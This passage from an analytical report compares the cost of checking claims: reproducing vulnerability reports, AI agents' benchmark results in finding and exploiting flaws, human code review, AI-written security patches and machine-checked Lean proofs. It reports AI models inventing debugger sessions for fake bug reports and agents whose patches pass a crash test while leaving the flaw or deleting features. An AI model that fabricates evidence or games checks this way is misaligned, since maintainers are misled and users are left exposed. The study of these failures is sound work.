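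In the second stage, the analysts found that the default way of running the proof of concept was wrong in 74 cases and the default installation was wrong in 43. The proof of concept itself was the problem in 38. They solved 68 of the 74 cases by reading reports about similar flaws, so familiarity with a type of flaw can make up for a poor report. They also corrected errors in 33 proofs of concept. Some were as small as a typo, but others were missing files that took days or weeks to replace.

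Some flaws depended on a condition that nobody had mentioned. Three reports attributed flaws to version 8.6 of coreutils, a collection of basic Linux commands, but the flaws existed only in copies that the distributor SUSE had modified. A checker who installed the same version on Ubuntu would not have found them. Another flaw appeared only if PHP, a programming language for websites, had been built with a particular graphics library, which the reporter could have mentioned in one line.

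### Finding compared with reproducing

BountyBench gives AI agents separate Detect, Exploit and Patch tasks for each flaw. In Detect, an agent gets the software and has to find a flaw. In Exploit, it gets a description of a known flaw and has to write a script that demonstrates it, which Zhang and colleagues compare to a vendor reproducing a report. In Patch, it has to fix the flaw. Comparing an agent's Detect and Exploit results directly measures how much harder it is to find a flaw than to reproduce one.

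The agents had up to three attempts at each task. The last column compares the cost of one success in Detect with the cost of one in Exploit, based on the published costs of running the models.

| Agent, 2025 | Detect | Exploit | Cost of a Detect success relative to an Exploit success |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Codex CLI with o3 | 12.5% | 47.5% | 14 times |
| Anthropic's Claude Code | 5% | 57.5% | 53 times |
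| Researchers' own agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% | 67.5% | 44 times |

These ratios are rough, because 12.5% is only five flaws and 5% is two. They probably also exaggerate the gap. An agent that found a real flaw the researchers hadn't included could get credit only if its attack broke something they were monitoring. And the agents in Exploit received the check they had to pass and all the information they needed, which is more than the reports in Mu's study provided.

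Even a small hint helped agents find flaws. Agents given only the general type of weakness found flaws worth $18,705 in bounties, compared with $9,700 for agents given no hint.

In *CyberGym*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on 1,507 flaws that Google's automated testing service, OSS-Fuzz, had found in open-source projects. In the main task, an agent gets the code and a short description of the flaw, and has to produce an input that crashes the vulnerable version but not the fixed one. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did this for 9.4% of the flaws with a description and 3.5% without one. The best score in the paper was 22%, by GPT-5 on a sample of 300 flaws.

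All these scores are now out of date. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a post by the security company depthfirst, gives a score of 83.1% for Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026 and says several companies have since reported more than 90%. depthfirst warns that a difference between 90% and 95% may come more from tuning for this test than from greater ability in real security work.

Agents can also start from a public CVE entry, without a prepared test environment. For *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) built a system that divides the work among several agents. Some collect the source code and any published advice, and others rebuild the vulnerable software, write an exploit and a program to check it. Further agents criticise the results and send faulty work back.

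The system reproduced 428 of 841 recent vulnerabilities, or 51%, at an average cost of $2.77 each. If that average includes the failures, each success cost about $5.44. Mu's analysts needed ten hours per flaw, which would cost $1,000 at $100 an hour. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different flaws, and the agents could often read the patch, which doesn't exist yet when a new report arrives. But the difference is so large that it is hard to doubt that AI can reproduce flaws cheaply, at least in the half of cases where it works.

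Agents have become much better at finding flaws too. Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026), in *CyberGym-E2E*, gave agents code with known flaws but no descriptions of them, and allowed $10 and 90 minutes per task. GPT-5.4 triggered a crash in 67.9% of 920 tasks, but found and fixed the particular flaw the researchers had in mind in only 22.2%.

The higher figure is the relevant one for bounty hunters, who can report any flaw they find. A triager has to reproduce the specific flaw in the report. When any flaw counts, finding one is now not much harder for AI agents than reproducing a given one.

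More recently, Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) reported a score of 78% for GPT-6 Sol as of 5 November, with an average of 1.34 dollars and 12 minutes per test. In about half the tests, the model must find an input that crashes the program without being given a description of the flaw. In the rest, it must write a patch. Even if GPT-6 Sol passed every patch test, it must have found a crashing input in more than half of the others. Vals AI counts refusals as failures, so the scores can understate what a model can do.

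In 2025, an agent given a description of the flaw did several times better than one without. By late 2026, an agent could often find a flaw unaided for a dollar or two. Checking whether a crash occurs is still cheap, but its advantage over finding the flaw is no longer as large as BountyBench measured.

### Invented evidence and the wrong crash

A report can describe a successful run that never took place. In his October 2026 slides, Stenberg debunks a fake report to curl that included a session in a debugger, a tool for examining a program as it runs. The session showed the contents of the processor's registers at the moment of the supposed crash. An AI model had invented the session, the crash never happened, and the function that the report blamed did not exist.

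Debugger output is now as easy to fake as good writing, so triagers should give it little weight until they have run the input themselves. Fake exploits can also mislead security teams that never receive the report. A team that treats public exploit code as a sign of danger without running it may prioritize the wrong flaw.

Even code that runs can mislead, because a script can print that it has confirmed a vulnerability whether or not it has. One of the successful scripts in BountyBench ends with such a message, although in that case it was true. BountyBench guards against false messages by also running the script on a patched copy, where it has to fail. The triager of a new report usually has no patched copy, so they have to look for the exploit's effect directly.

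An input can also cause a real crash by triggering a flaw other than the intended one. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, examined a run in which GLM-5.3 passed 85.3% of CyberGym's tasks. They concluded that 89 of its 1,286 successful inputs had triggered a different flaw, and they couldn't identify the flaw for ten more. Without these 99, the score falls to 78.8%.

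In one of these cases, the task was to reproduce a flaw in how HarfBuzz, a text layout program, reads a certain kind of table in font files. The model's input contained no such table and crashed the code for a different font format. The input passed because the fixed version happened to repair that second flaw too.

Misleading descriptions probably caused some of these errors. In 110 of the 1,507 tasks, Ding and Wu judged that both the description and the patch pointed to a different flaw from the one in the reference crash. In those tasks, 40% of the successful inputs triggered something else, compared with 3.7% in tasks where they found no inconsistency.

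The test also wrongly failed the model in 20 cases where it had triggered the right flaw, because its input crashed the supposedly fixed version too. Ding and Wu relied heavily on an AI model for these verdicts and did not validate them independently, so the exact numbers may be wrong. Still, the HarfBuzz case shows that an input can crash the old version but not the new one without triggering the reported flaw.

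A crash that doesn't come from the reported flaw may still be useful to a vendor. The agents that Wang and colleagues tested produced 759 inputs that crashed the patched version as well as the old one. Of these, 35 also crashed the latest version, and the researchers traced them to nine previously unknown flaws. But a triager who sees a crash and accepts the reporter's explanation may fix the wrong code.

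A proof of concept may also work only in a setup that no real user has. OSS-Fuzz tests software through small programs that feed data straight into one part of it. A real application might reject the same data earlier, in which case an attacker could never reach the flaw. depthfirst wants future benchmarks to test whether agents can judge if a flaw is reachable in a real application, and to measure how many false reports they produce for each confirmed flaw.

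### What a successful run leaves open

A successful run shows that the behaviour occurs in a particular version under particular conditions, but not whether it breaks a security promise. Most of Anthropic's November findings in curl did not break one.

A crash is easy to detect, but the vendor still has to decide whether an attacker gains anything by causing it. Before planting a secret, the checker must decide who should not be able to read it. The Lunary test likewise depends on a prior decision that users must not delete other people's projects. In both of these cases, someone has to settle part of the threat model before the run, and the run can then show whether an attacker can break the rule. If a reporter designs the test, the vendor has to check that it actually promised to enforce that rule.

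Judging severity takes further work, because a crash is weak evidence of what else an attacker could achieve. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* points out that a crash may not help an attacker go any further, and that an exploit that works reliably in a test configuration may fail against a better-protected target. *ExploitGym* treats turning a vulnerability into a working attack as a separate task for AI agents, and the agents succeeded in some cases even with widely used defences switched on. A triager therefore can't assume that a flaw is harmless just because the reporter demonstrated it with the defences switched off.

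Recognising duplicates also takes more than running the code. Comparing crash reports is quickest, but one flaw can crash a program in several places, and two flaws can crash it in the same place. Ding and Wu automatically matched 782 inputs to the intended flaw by comparing the type of error and the last three function calls before the crash. For another 638, a person or a tool had to trace the cause through the code, and about two thirds of those also turned out to be the intended flaw. In one case, two crashes in different places both came from a pointer to memory that the program had already moved.

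The number of crashes is therefore a poor guide to the number of flaws. Wang and colleagues had two models search the latest versions of 431 open-source projects, and the models triggered a total of 72 crashes. The researchers reviewed the crashes by hand and confirmed 25 distinct, previously unreported flaws.

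## How reliably can reviewers tell that code or a fix is safe?

A crash on the triager's machine shows that a program can fail. A maintainer who merges a patch or accepts a stranger's code needs to know that the code is safe for every input the program might receive, which no single run can establish. Researchers have tested how well people judge this by asking developers to review code with hidden flaws. They have also run harder tests on patches that pass the usual one.

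### Hidden flaws in short programs

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people to review about 140 lines of Java that manage employees' holidays. Most were software developers, and 105 had at least three years of professional experience. Each participant's code contained an ordinary bug and one of two security flaws, but the instructions did not mention security.

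Eighty participants reviewed code with a SQL injection flaw, in which a program pastes a user's input straight into a database command, so the user can type something that changes the command. Of these, 52 (65%) found the flaw. The other 66 participants reviewed code that accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could benefit by entering a negative one. Only 14 (21%) noticed. Both flaws come from failing to check input and have much the same fix, but SQL injection is a textbook example that developers have seen many times before.

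The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without revealing what or where it was, and let those who had missed it look again. Thirteen more people found the SQL injection and seven more found the unchecked number, which brought the totals to 81% and 32%. Sixty participants never found the vulnerability in the code they reviewed. Eight people who missed the unchecked number had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability.

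*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) describes a later experiment that tested whether instructions help. The 150 participants reviewed 160 lines of Java that registered users on a website and contained two flaws. After a database error, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an algorithm that attackers have long been able to break. Some participants received no security instructions, and some were told to look for security problems. Two other groups also got a checklist, either a general one with 22 questions or a short one with seven questions that all applied to this code.

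| Instructions | Participants | Found the logged password | Found the outdated algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None about security | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with the general checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with the short checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

One sentence of instruction raised the detection rate across both flaws from 12% to 54%, or about four and a half times. Braz and colleagues describe the improvement as eightfold, but that figure compares odds, meaning the number of flaws found divided by the number missed. The checklists added no statistically significant improvement.

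Even so, people who knew they were looking for security flaws, in code short enough to read in one sitting, missed the logged password more often than they found it. Real reviews are probably harder in one respect, because reviewers rarely see a vulnerability and so have little reason to expect one. Every program in these experiments had a vulnerability, whereas *Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes* (2014) found 413 vulnerable changes among 267,046 review requests in ten open-source projects, or about one in 650. On the other hand, real reviewers may do better because people who maintain a program know it much better than the participants did, and the participants were volunteers with nothing at stake except a five-dollar donation to charity.

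### Experience and time

Years of experience did not predict success in either experiment. In the 2021 study, people did better if they reviewed code often and if they usually thought about vulnerabilities while writing their own. The later study also linked that habit to finding the logged password. One reviewer who found the password without any security instructions worked at a bank that warns its staff about logging passwords.

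*Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, a Berkeley thesis, describes a study in which 30 paid reviewers examined a web application with seven known vulnerabilities. They found few of the flaws, and nobody found all seven. Their results varied widely, but neither experience nor education explained the differences. Reviewers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of their apparent skill may have been a greater willingness to report problems.

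Specialists may do considerably better. Two security engineers reviewed the code before the 2022 experiment, and each found both flaws. Two people are too few to estimate a detection rate, but their success suggests that the code was not unfairly obscure.

Participants who spent longer on the review were more likely to find the logged password, but the link between time and finding the outdated algorithm, MD5, was not statistically significant. This makes sense, because tracing a password into a log file takes patience, but a reviewer who doesn't know that MD5 is broken won't learn it by rereading the code. Many participants who missed MD5 gave lack of knowledge as the reason. More review time should therefore help reviewers find some flaws but make little difference for others.

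Neither experiment varied the length of the code, so they can't show how quickly detection falls as a change gets longer. Reviewers presumably do worse on a change of thousands of lines than these participants did on 160, but any estimate of how much worse would be a guess.

### What a clean review is worth

Suppose one change in ten contains a flaw like the logged password. If a reviewer with no security instructions has a 3% detection rate and raises no objection to a change, the chance that it contains a flaw falls from 10% to 9.7%, so the maintainer learns almost nothing from the review. The chance falls to 5.7% if the reviewer was looking for security problems and found none.

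If five such reviewers all found nothing, the chance would fall to about 0.5%. That assumes they miss flaws independently, which they probably don't. If most developers overlook the unchecked number because they have never seen that kind of attack, a second and third developer are likely to overlook it too. Adding reviewers with similar training therefore lowers the chance by less than calculated, and it multiplies the cost.

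### Patches that stop one input

Patches are easier to study than whole programs because researchers know which flaw the patch should remove. The usual test is to rerun the original proof of concept, and the patch passes if the program no longer crashes.

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a bug in mruby, a small version of the programming language Ruby, to show how a patch can pass this test and still be wrong. In mruby, a compiler translates a program into simpler instructions, which a virtual machine then runs. When a function receives 15 or more values, the compiler should pack them into a list, but because of a wrong number in its code, it sometimes left 15 values unpacked. Because the count was 15, the virtual machine treated an ordinary value as the address of a list and read memory it should not have touched.

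mruby's developers corrected the number in the compiler. An AI agent instead added a check to the virtual machine, at the place where the crash occurred, to make sure that the value really was a list. This stopped the reported crash. But other parts of the virtual machine make the same assumption without the check, so a similar command still triggers the flaw. And if the first of the 15 values happens to be a list, it passes the check, and the program carries on with the wrong data without crashing at all.

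Agents often patch the place where a program crashes. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol stopped the original crash in 97.3% of an older set of 300 tasks. In 92 of those tasks, the human developers had made their fix outside the functions listed in the crash report, but Codex changed a listed function in 64% of those 92.

Shen and colleagues built a harder test from 213 vulnerabilities of this kind. They moved old flaws into newer versions of the software and rewrote the surrounding code so that an AI model could not just repeat a repair from its training data. They also prepared a correct patch for each flaw by hand. Then they used fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of automatically varied inputs, to collect more inputs that trigger each flaw, along with harmless ones. To pass, a patch had to prevent all the crashes those inputs caused, produce the same results as the correct patch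 on the harmless inputs, and pass the project's own tests.

| Agent | Stops the original crash | Stops the related crashes too | Passes every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| Average of 11 agents | 83.1% | 65.9% | 45.3% |

A maintainer who relied on the original proof of concept would have accepted 207 patches from Codex, of which 81 (39%) were wrong. The maintainer also couldn't have distinguished between the agents in the first three rows, although one did much worse than the other two under the full test.

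About half of Codex's 81 failures were local checks like the one in mruby. Other agents' patches avoided the crash by damaging the program. Buttercup, for example, stopped an overflow in nDPI, a tool for analysing network traffic, by deleting the whole block of code that extracted information about encrypted connections, so users lost that feature. When the researchers raised the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task, Codex's success rate rose only from 59.2% to 61.5%.

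These rates are probably too pessimistic for vulnerabilities in general, because Shen and colleagues deliberately chose flaws whose cause lies away from the crash. An ordinary maintainer also can't run the full test, since it compares each patch with a correct one, which the maintainer doesn't yet have. The maintainer could instead compare the patched program with the vulnerable version, but a good repair sometimes has to change what the program does, and this comparison would count that change as an error.

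Some bad patches pass even the full test. The researchers read the Codex patches that had passed and found that 7.1% still left the cause partly in place.

### What experts find after the tests

Meta's *AutoPatchBench* (2025) compared automatic tests with expert judgement, using models that are now old. The models produced a patch that built correctly and stopped the original crash for about 60% of the flaws, but for only 5 to 11% did they produce one that also survived fuzzing and a comparison with the developers' own repair. Security experts then examined 44 patches by Llama 4 Maverick that had survived ten minutes of fuzzing, and accepted five of them.

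The automatic comparison passed 12 of those 44 patches, including all five good ones, so it was wrong about seven. The experts had to examine almost nine patches for each one they accepted. If they had read only the patches that passed, that number would have fallen to between two and three.

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran the AI Cyber Challenge for systems that find and repair vulnerabilities without human help. *PatchIsland* (2026) explains that the organisers checked the submitted patches by hand afterwards, because a patch could stop the crash, pass the functional tests and still be wrong. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (2026) reports that 83.8% of Team Atlanta's patches and 79.2% of Trail of Bits' were accepted, compared with 31.7% and 23.3% for two other teams. The more accurate systems tried several crashing inputs, ran a fuzzer on the patched program,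 or had a model criticise the patch before submitting it.

The researchers also ran two simpler patching agents on the competition's 63 vulnerabilities and had two experts check the results. These figures include the cost of the experts' checks.

| Agent | Passed every automatic test | Rejected by the experts | Cost of the AI model | Expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 | 20 (38%) | $120 | one person-week |
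| MultiRetrieval | 57 | 26 (46%) | $222 | one person-week |

Some rejected patches put an arbitrary limit on an endless loop instead of removing its cause. One patch for an image library stopped the crash but gave pixels at the edge of the picture the wrong colour. The functional tests did not cover these problems.

If a person-week is 40 hours and an expert costs $100 an hour, checking each set of patches cost $4,000. That is 18 times what the model cost for MultiRetrieval and 33 times what it cost for Claude Code. For each Claude Code patch they accepted, the experts spent about 73 minutes, while the model cost less than four dollars. "One person-week" is a round number, and the experts knew which flaw each patch was meant to remove. But the estimate would have to be off by days for checking to have cost no more than the model.

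### Incomplete fixes by people

Human developers also leave flaws only partly fixed. Shen and colleagues examined the original patches for their test and found that some changes labelled as security fixes had not removed the cause of the flaw. They discarded those cases. Wu built Klaus, a tool that looks for incorrect or incomplete patches to the kernel, the central component of an operating system. It found regressions and security problems that people had missed in patches that developers had presumably considered good enough.

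An incomplete fix can be worse than a delayed one. Once a project publishes a patch, anyone can see which code it changed and look nearby for flaws it missed. For example, an attacker who read the agent's patch for mruby would learn that one routine had needed a check and could search for others that still lacked it. Users would believe that updating had made them safe. These cases show that fixes can leave such flaws, but not how often attackers have exploited them.

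### Passing the tests and being merged

AI developers also often use automatic tests to measure progress on ordinary software. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, consists of 500 real problems from open-source projects. A model proposes a change, and the benchmark runs tests based on the project developers' own change. *Are “Solved Issues” in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that tests are rarely exhaustive, so a change can pass them and still not do what the developers wanted.

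METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, who decide which changes those projects accept, to review 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed code changes). *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports the results. The pull requests came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025 and covered 95 problems. The maintainers did not know who or what had written each one, and decided whether they would merge it or ask for changes.

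The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had merged. They accepted only 68%, although on average they judged the changes to be about 90% of the way to acceptable. Competent maintainers evidently disagree about the last details, so the verdict on a sound change depends partly on who reviews it.

METR therefore expressed the models' results as a share of that 68%. For example, a model scores 50% if maintainers would merge 34% of its changes. On this scale, the models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automatic tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged as they stood.

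Many of those changes were not dangerous. Maintainers rejected changes for three main kinds of reason: the code was poor or ignored the project's conventions, it broke something else, or it didn't solve the problem. Only the last two concern correctness. The models also had only one attempt, whereas human contributors can normally revise a change after a review, and METR thinks better instructions might remove many of the faults. The maintainers worked without the automatic checks that their projects normally run. So the 24 points measure the gap between passing the tests and being ready to merge, and the gap in safety could be smaller or larger.

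Tests can also reject valid code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that tests taken from a pull request can be too strict, because they were written to check one particular solution. This was rare in METR's small sample. Maintainers reviewed AI-written changes that had failed the tests for 27 problems, and found a valid change for only one of those problems.

METR asked the maintainers to record how long each review took and how long they would have needed to write the change themselves. Comparing those times would show directly how much time reviewing a change saves over writing it, but METR's report doesn't include them.

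Evidence on how much reviewing AI-written code adds to maintainers' work is otherwise anecdotal. Stenberg writes in his weekly email of 21 November 2026 that he now spends more of his time than usual reviewing and commenting on pull requests. curl had already merged code from more than 200 people in 2026, more than in any earlier year, and many contributors had clearly used AI. He welcomes this because new contributors enlarge the development team, but the maintainers who assess curl's vulnerability reports also have more proposed fixes to read.

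### Confirming a flaw and vouching for a fix

If claims about all inputs are harder to check, people should be worse at judging that code is safe than at confirming a reported flaw, and the results point that way. Mu's analysts eventually reproduced 95.9% of the flaws they were given, whereas reviewers who were looking for security problems found two well-known flaws 46% and 61% of the time. The exact gap doesn't mean much, because the analysts had reports to guide them and spent an average of ten hours on each flaw, while the reviewers were volunteers who presumably spent far less.

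In the 2021 experiment by Braz and colleagues, learning only that a vulnerability existed helped about half of those who had missed the SQL injection, but just 13% of those who had missed the unchecked number. With a useful report, the checker also learns where to look and what to try.

Contrary to expectation, Mu's analysts needed far longer to reproduce a flaw than the AI Cyber Challenge experts needed to judge a patch, mainly because the analysts had to rebuild old software from incomplete descriptions. AI agents can now do much of that rebuilding for a few dollars, and a crash then confirms that the flaw has been reproduced. In the patch studies, experts rejected more than a third of the patches that had already passed every available automated test.

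Refuting a report is difficult in the same way as approving a patch. The AI Cyber Challenge gave competing systems 13 reports of possible vulnerabilities, five of them false. Some teams' systems accepted a report only if they had an input that triggered the flaw, so they had no way to declare a report false.

Maintainers reduce the risk by combining tests with review, but many errors can remain. Of every 100 Codex patches in *PatchBench* that stopped the original crash, about 39 were wrong. Suppose a reviewer catches half of the wrong ones, roughly the rate at which alerted developers found the planted flaws, and never rejects a good patch. The reviewer would then accept about 80 patches, almost a quarter of them wrong.

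## How much checking does a machine-checked proof save?

The tests in the patch studies could cover only some of the inputs a program might receive. A mathematical proof can cover all of them, but somebody has to check the proof. A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. People still have to decide whether the proved statement is the one they wanted.

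### What the computer checks

A proof in a journal skips steps that the author expects readers to fill in. In Lean, software expands the proof until every step follows from earlier ones by one of a small number of logical rules. A small part of Lean called the kernel then checks the steps one at a time. For example, if earlier steps show that *n* is even and that the square of every even number is even, the kernel accepts the conclusion that *n*² is even. If either premise is missing, it rejects the step.

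The kernel's check does not depend on how anyone found the proof. An AI model may have written it, and the software that expanded it may have errors, but a proof with a false step would pass only if the kernel accepted that step. A formal proof is therefore a witness for a claim about infinitely many cases.

An author can leave a gap in a proof with the word "sorry", which Lean accepts with a warning, or add an axiom, an assumption that Lean takes as true. One command lists all the axioms and gaps that a theorem relies on. The kernel can also contain mistakes, and Lean's has had at least one that could have made it accept a false proof, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena Project blog.

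Buzzard worries more about mistakes in the statement being proved. Fermat's Last Theorem rules out positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* with *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. He shows a short Lean version that looks right but allows any natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, that version is false. Anyone could disprove it in a line or two, and Lean would certify the disproof, which would look like a refutation of Fermat.

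A statement can also be too weak. Suppose someone adds the condition that *a* equals *b*. The equation becomes 2*aⁿ* = *cⁿ*, which has no solution because the number of factors of two in *cⁿ* is a multiple of *n*, while the number in 2*aⁿ* is one more than a multiple of *n*. Lean would rightly accept this proof, but the hard cases, where *a* and *b* differ, would remain open. A reader would notice the extra condition in a two-line statement but might miss it in a definition thousands of lines away.

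### Twelve referees and the Kepler conjecture

In 1998 Thomas Hales, helped by his student Samuel Ferguson, announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges. That pyramid fills about 74%. The proof combined some 300 pages of argument with about three gigabytes of programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to twelve referees. After several years, they reported that they were 99% certain it was correct, but they could not certify all the computer calculations and had no energy left to continue. The journal published the proof in 2005.

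If each referee gave the proof only one day a month for four years, the panel spent 576 days on it, or more than two and a half working years. In 2003, Hales started a formal proof to remove the remaining doubt, expecting it to take about twenty person-years. He and 21 colleagues finished in 2014. The formal proof gave more certainty than the referees could, but it almost certainly took more work than the refereeing.

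Another formal proof of that period took a similar amount of work. Han (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reports that 15 people needed six years to formalise the Feit–Thompson theorem, an important result about groups, which describe symmetry mathematically. In 2026 a team using AI agents formalised that theorem and three related ones in about seven months.

### Fifteen thousand pages in 24 days

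The Feit–Thompson theorem is one step towards the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof of the classification runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Few people could have checked it all. Remmert and Waldecker, in *Big mathematics*, see its history as an opportunity to study the role of trust and consensus in mathematics. In 1983 mathematicians announced that the proof was complete, but it still had a gap, which took another 1,221 pages to close in 2004, according to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026).

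In an online discussion joined by Carneiro (2024), another participant said the proof of the classification was so long that having people formalise it was hopeless, and suggested it as a challenge for AI. Two years later, staff at Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents that formalised it in 24 days. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the formal proof is about 43.1 million lines of Lean.

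| Theorem | Who wrote the formal proof | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture | 22 people | 11 years |
| Feit–Thompson theorem | 15 people | 6 years |
| Classification of finite simple groups | dozens of AI agents directed by Axiom's staff | 24 days |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | dozens of AI agents directed by one Anthropic researcher | 11 days |

Formalizing the classification still took human time. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors. If each had worked eight hours a day for the 24 days, they would have spent 5,952 hours, or 24 minutes per page of the original proof. This probably overestimates the work done in those 24 days, but it leaves out earlier preparation and the cost of running the agents.

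The agents also found errors that human readers had missed or silently corrected. Most were small, such as typos, wrong table entries and missing conditions, but Axiom counted 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most serious involved the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which the classification depends on. According to Huxiu, a 1986 argument by Walter relied on a property that fails for the group PSL₂(49). Cook (2026) points out in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem itself is true. Axiom worked with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon on a different proof, which used a theory Solomon had developed in 1976 and required a new theorem.

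The faulty argument had been in print for 40 years. The classification that human referees had accepted was true, but their approval was a poor guide to whether each step was correct.

### Reading the statement

To know what Axiom proved, someone has to read the definitions behind the final theorem. According to Xena Project, these take up about 5,600 lines of the library that the statement imports, which has more than 250,000. The definitions include most of the sporadic groups, the 26 finite simple groups that belong to no infinite family. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

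Suppose a specialist needs a minute for each line of the definitions and an hour for each page of the original proof. Reading the definitions would take about 93 hours, and reading the proof would take 15,000 hours, or more than eight working years. Even if the definitions took ten times as long, the formal proof would save over 90% of the reading time.

The proof is also evidence that the definitions are right, and Buzzard considers it by far the best evidence. The theorem states that every finite simple group is on the list. If a wrong definition had left out a real sporadic group, the theorem would be false and nobody could have proved it. But an error that added an extra group to the list would leave the theorem true, only weaker than intended, so the proof doesn't rule out that kind of error.

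Sometimes the formal statement alone takes a lot of work. A formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relies on over 10,000 lines of new code because Lean's standard library lacks the necessary definitions. People have carefully checked that library, but someone still has to check the new code.

Anyone who doubts a formal proof can run it through Lean again, but they may need a more powerful computer than their own. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he received 13 million lines of code. He put the AI-written code in an isolated environment in case it did something harmful, such as deleting his files, and his machine soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic he could say nothing about the proof until he saw it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof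 compiled on it.

### Code that proves something else

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and about 290 of their theorems came with Lean code. Buzzard reports that the code for around 38 of these, or 13%, did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is one of the paper's corollaries.

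Readers can easily take the existence of Lean code as a guarantee of the whole paper. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen writes about an OpenAI proof that settled a problem he had worked on for years. He had been too busy to read it but presumed it was correct, partly because there was "supposedly a Lean formalization". That is a reasonable first guess for an expert with little time, but for about one in eight of the theorems Buzzard counted, the Lean code proved a different theorem from the one in the paper.

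OpenAI has retracted three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error, a kind of mistake that Lean would have caught. Google DeepMind says in *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-written formalisations, that Lean has checked the proofs but people still need to verify whether the formal statements match the original papers.

### Five experts and one theorem

The best-documented check of a statement concerns quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, which is half of a problem that carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Huxiu's *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026) puts the proof at 1,147 pages, and Antipov (2026), in *Нейросеть OpenAI поставила физиков в тупик*, wrote that nobody could fully understand it.

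A committee of five physicists and mathematicians nevertheless accepted the result. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote on 3 November, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, that they were comparing the Lean definitions and problem statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the formal proof with the informal version. They had finished by the time of their 25 November statement, so the review ended between 8 and 30 days after OpenAI's announcement. They did not say how many hours they spent.

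In the later statement, Douglas and colleagues wrote that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced", since a computer settles whether the proof is valid. OpenAI had constructed a theory, but its original formal theorem was slightly too weak to show that this was Yang–Mills theory. To prove that something exists, an author lists the properties it must have and constructs an example with those properties. If the list is too short, a different object may also satisfy it. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's construction passed them.

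Few checkers could have written such tests. One of the five, Arthur Jaffe, had helped define the problem by writing the official prize description, *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, with Witten. A software maintainer has a similar advantage when deciding whether a bug breaks a promise the maintainer made.

The committee also criticised the submission for not properly crediting the earlier work its construction builds on. Lean can't detect this, because a proof step is valid no matter who thought of it first. Checking credit requires someone who knows the earlier work, as does deciding whether a vulnerability report is new.

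Critics objected when the committee withheld the proof during its review. After that experience, the committee thinks a short, fixed delay is worthwhile, but it wants physicists to agree on a policy through open discussion. In the meantime, it has released all of OpenAI's remaining material, marked as unassessed. It has also received several claims from other people and can't promise to review them all.

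Claims that compile are much easier to produce than expert reviews of their statements. In July 2025, Washburn announced a Lean proof of Yang–Mills existence and the mass gap, the two halves of the prize problem (*New Member*, 2025). The code was 9,250 lines long and, by his account, had no gaps or added axioms. Its final theorem states that there are objects satisfying a condition named "is_pure_su3_ym", and what this means depends on how the code defines the condition, not on its name. Mathematicians still regarded the mass gap as open in November 2026, so the fact that the code compiled had evidently not convinced them.

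### When the theorem is right and its meaning isn't obvious

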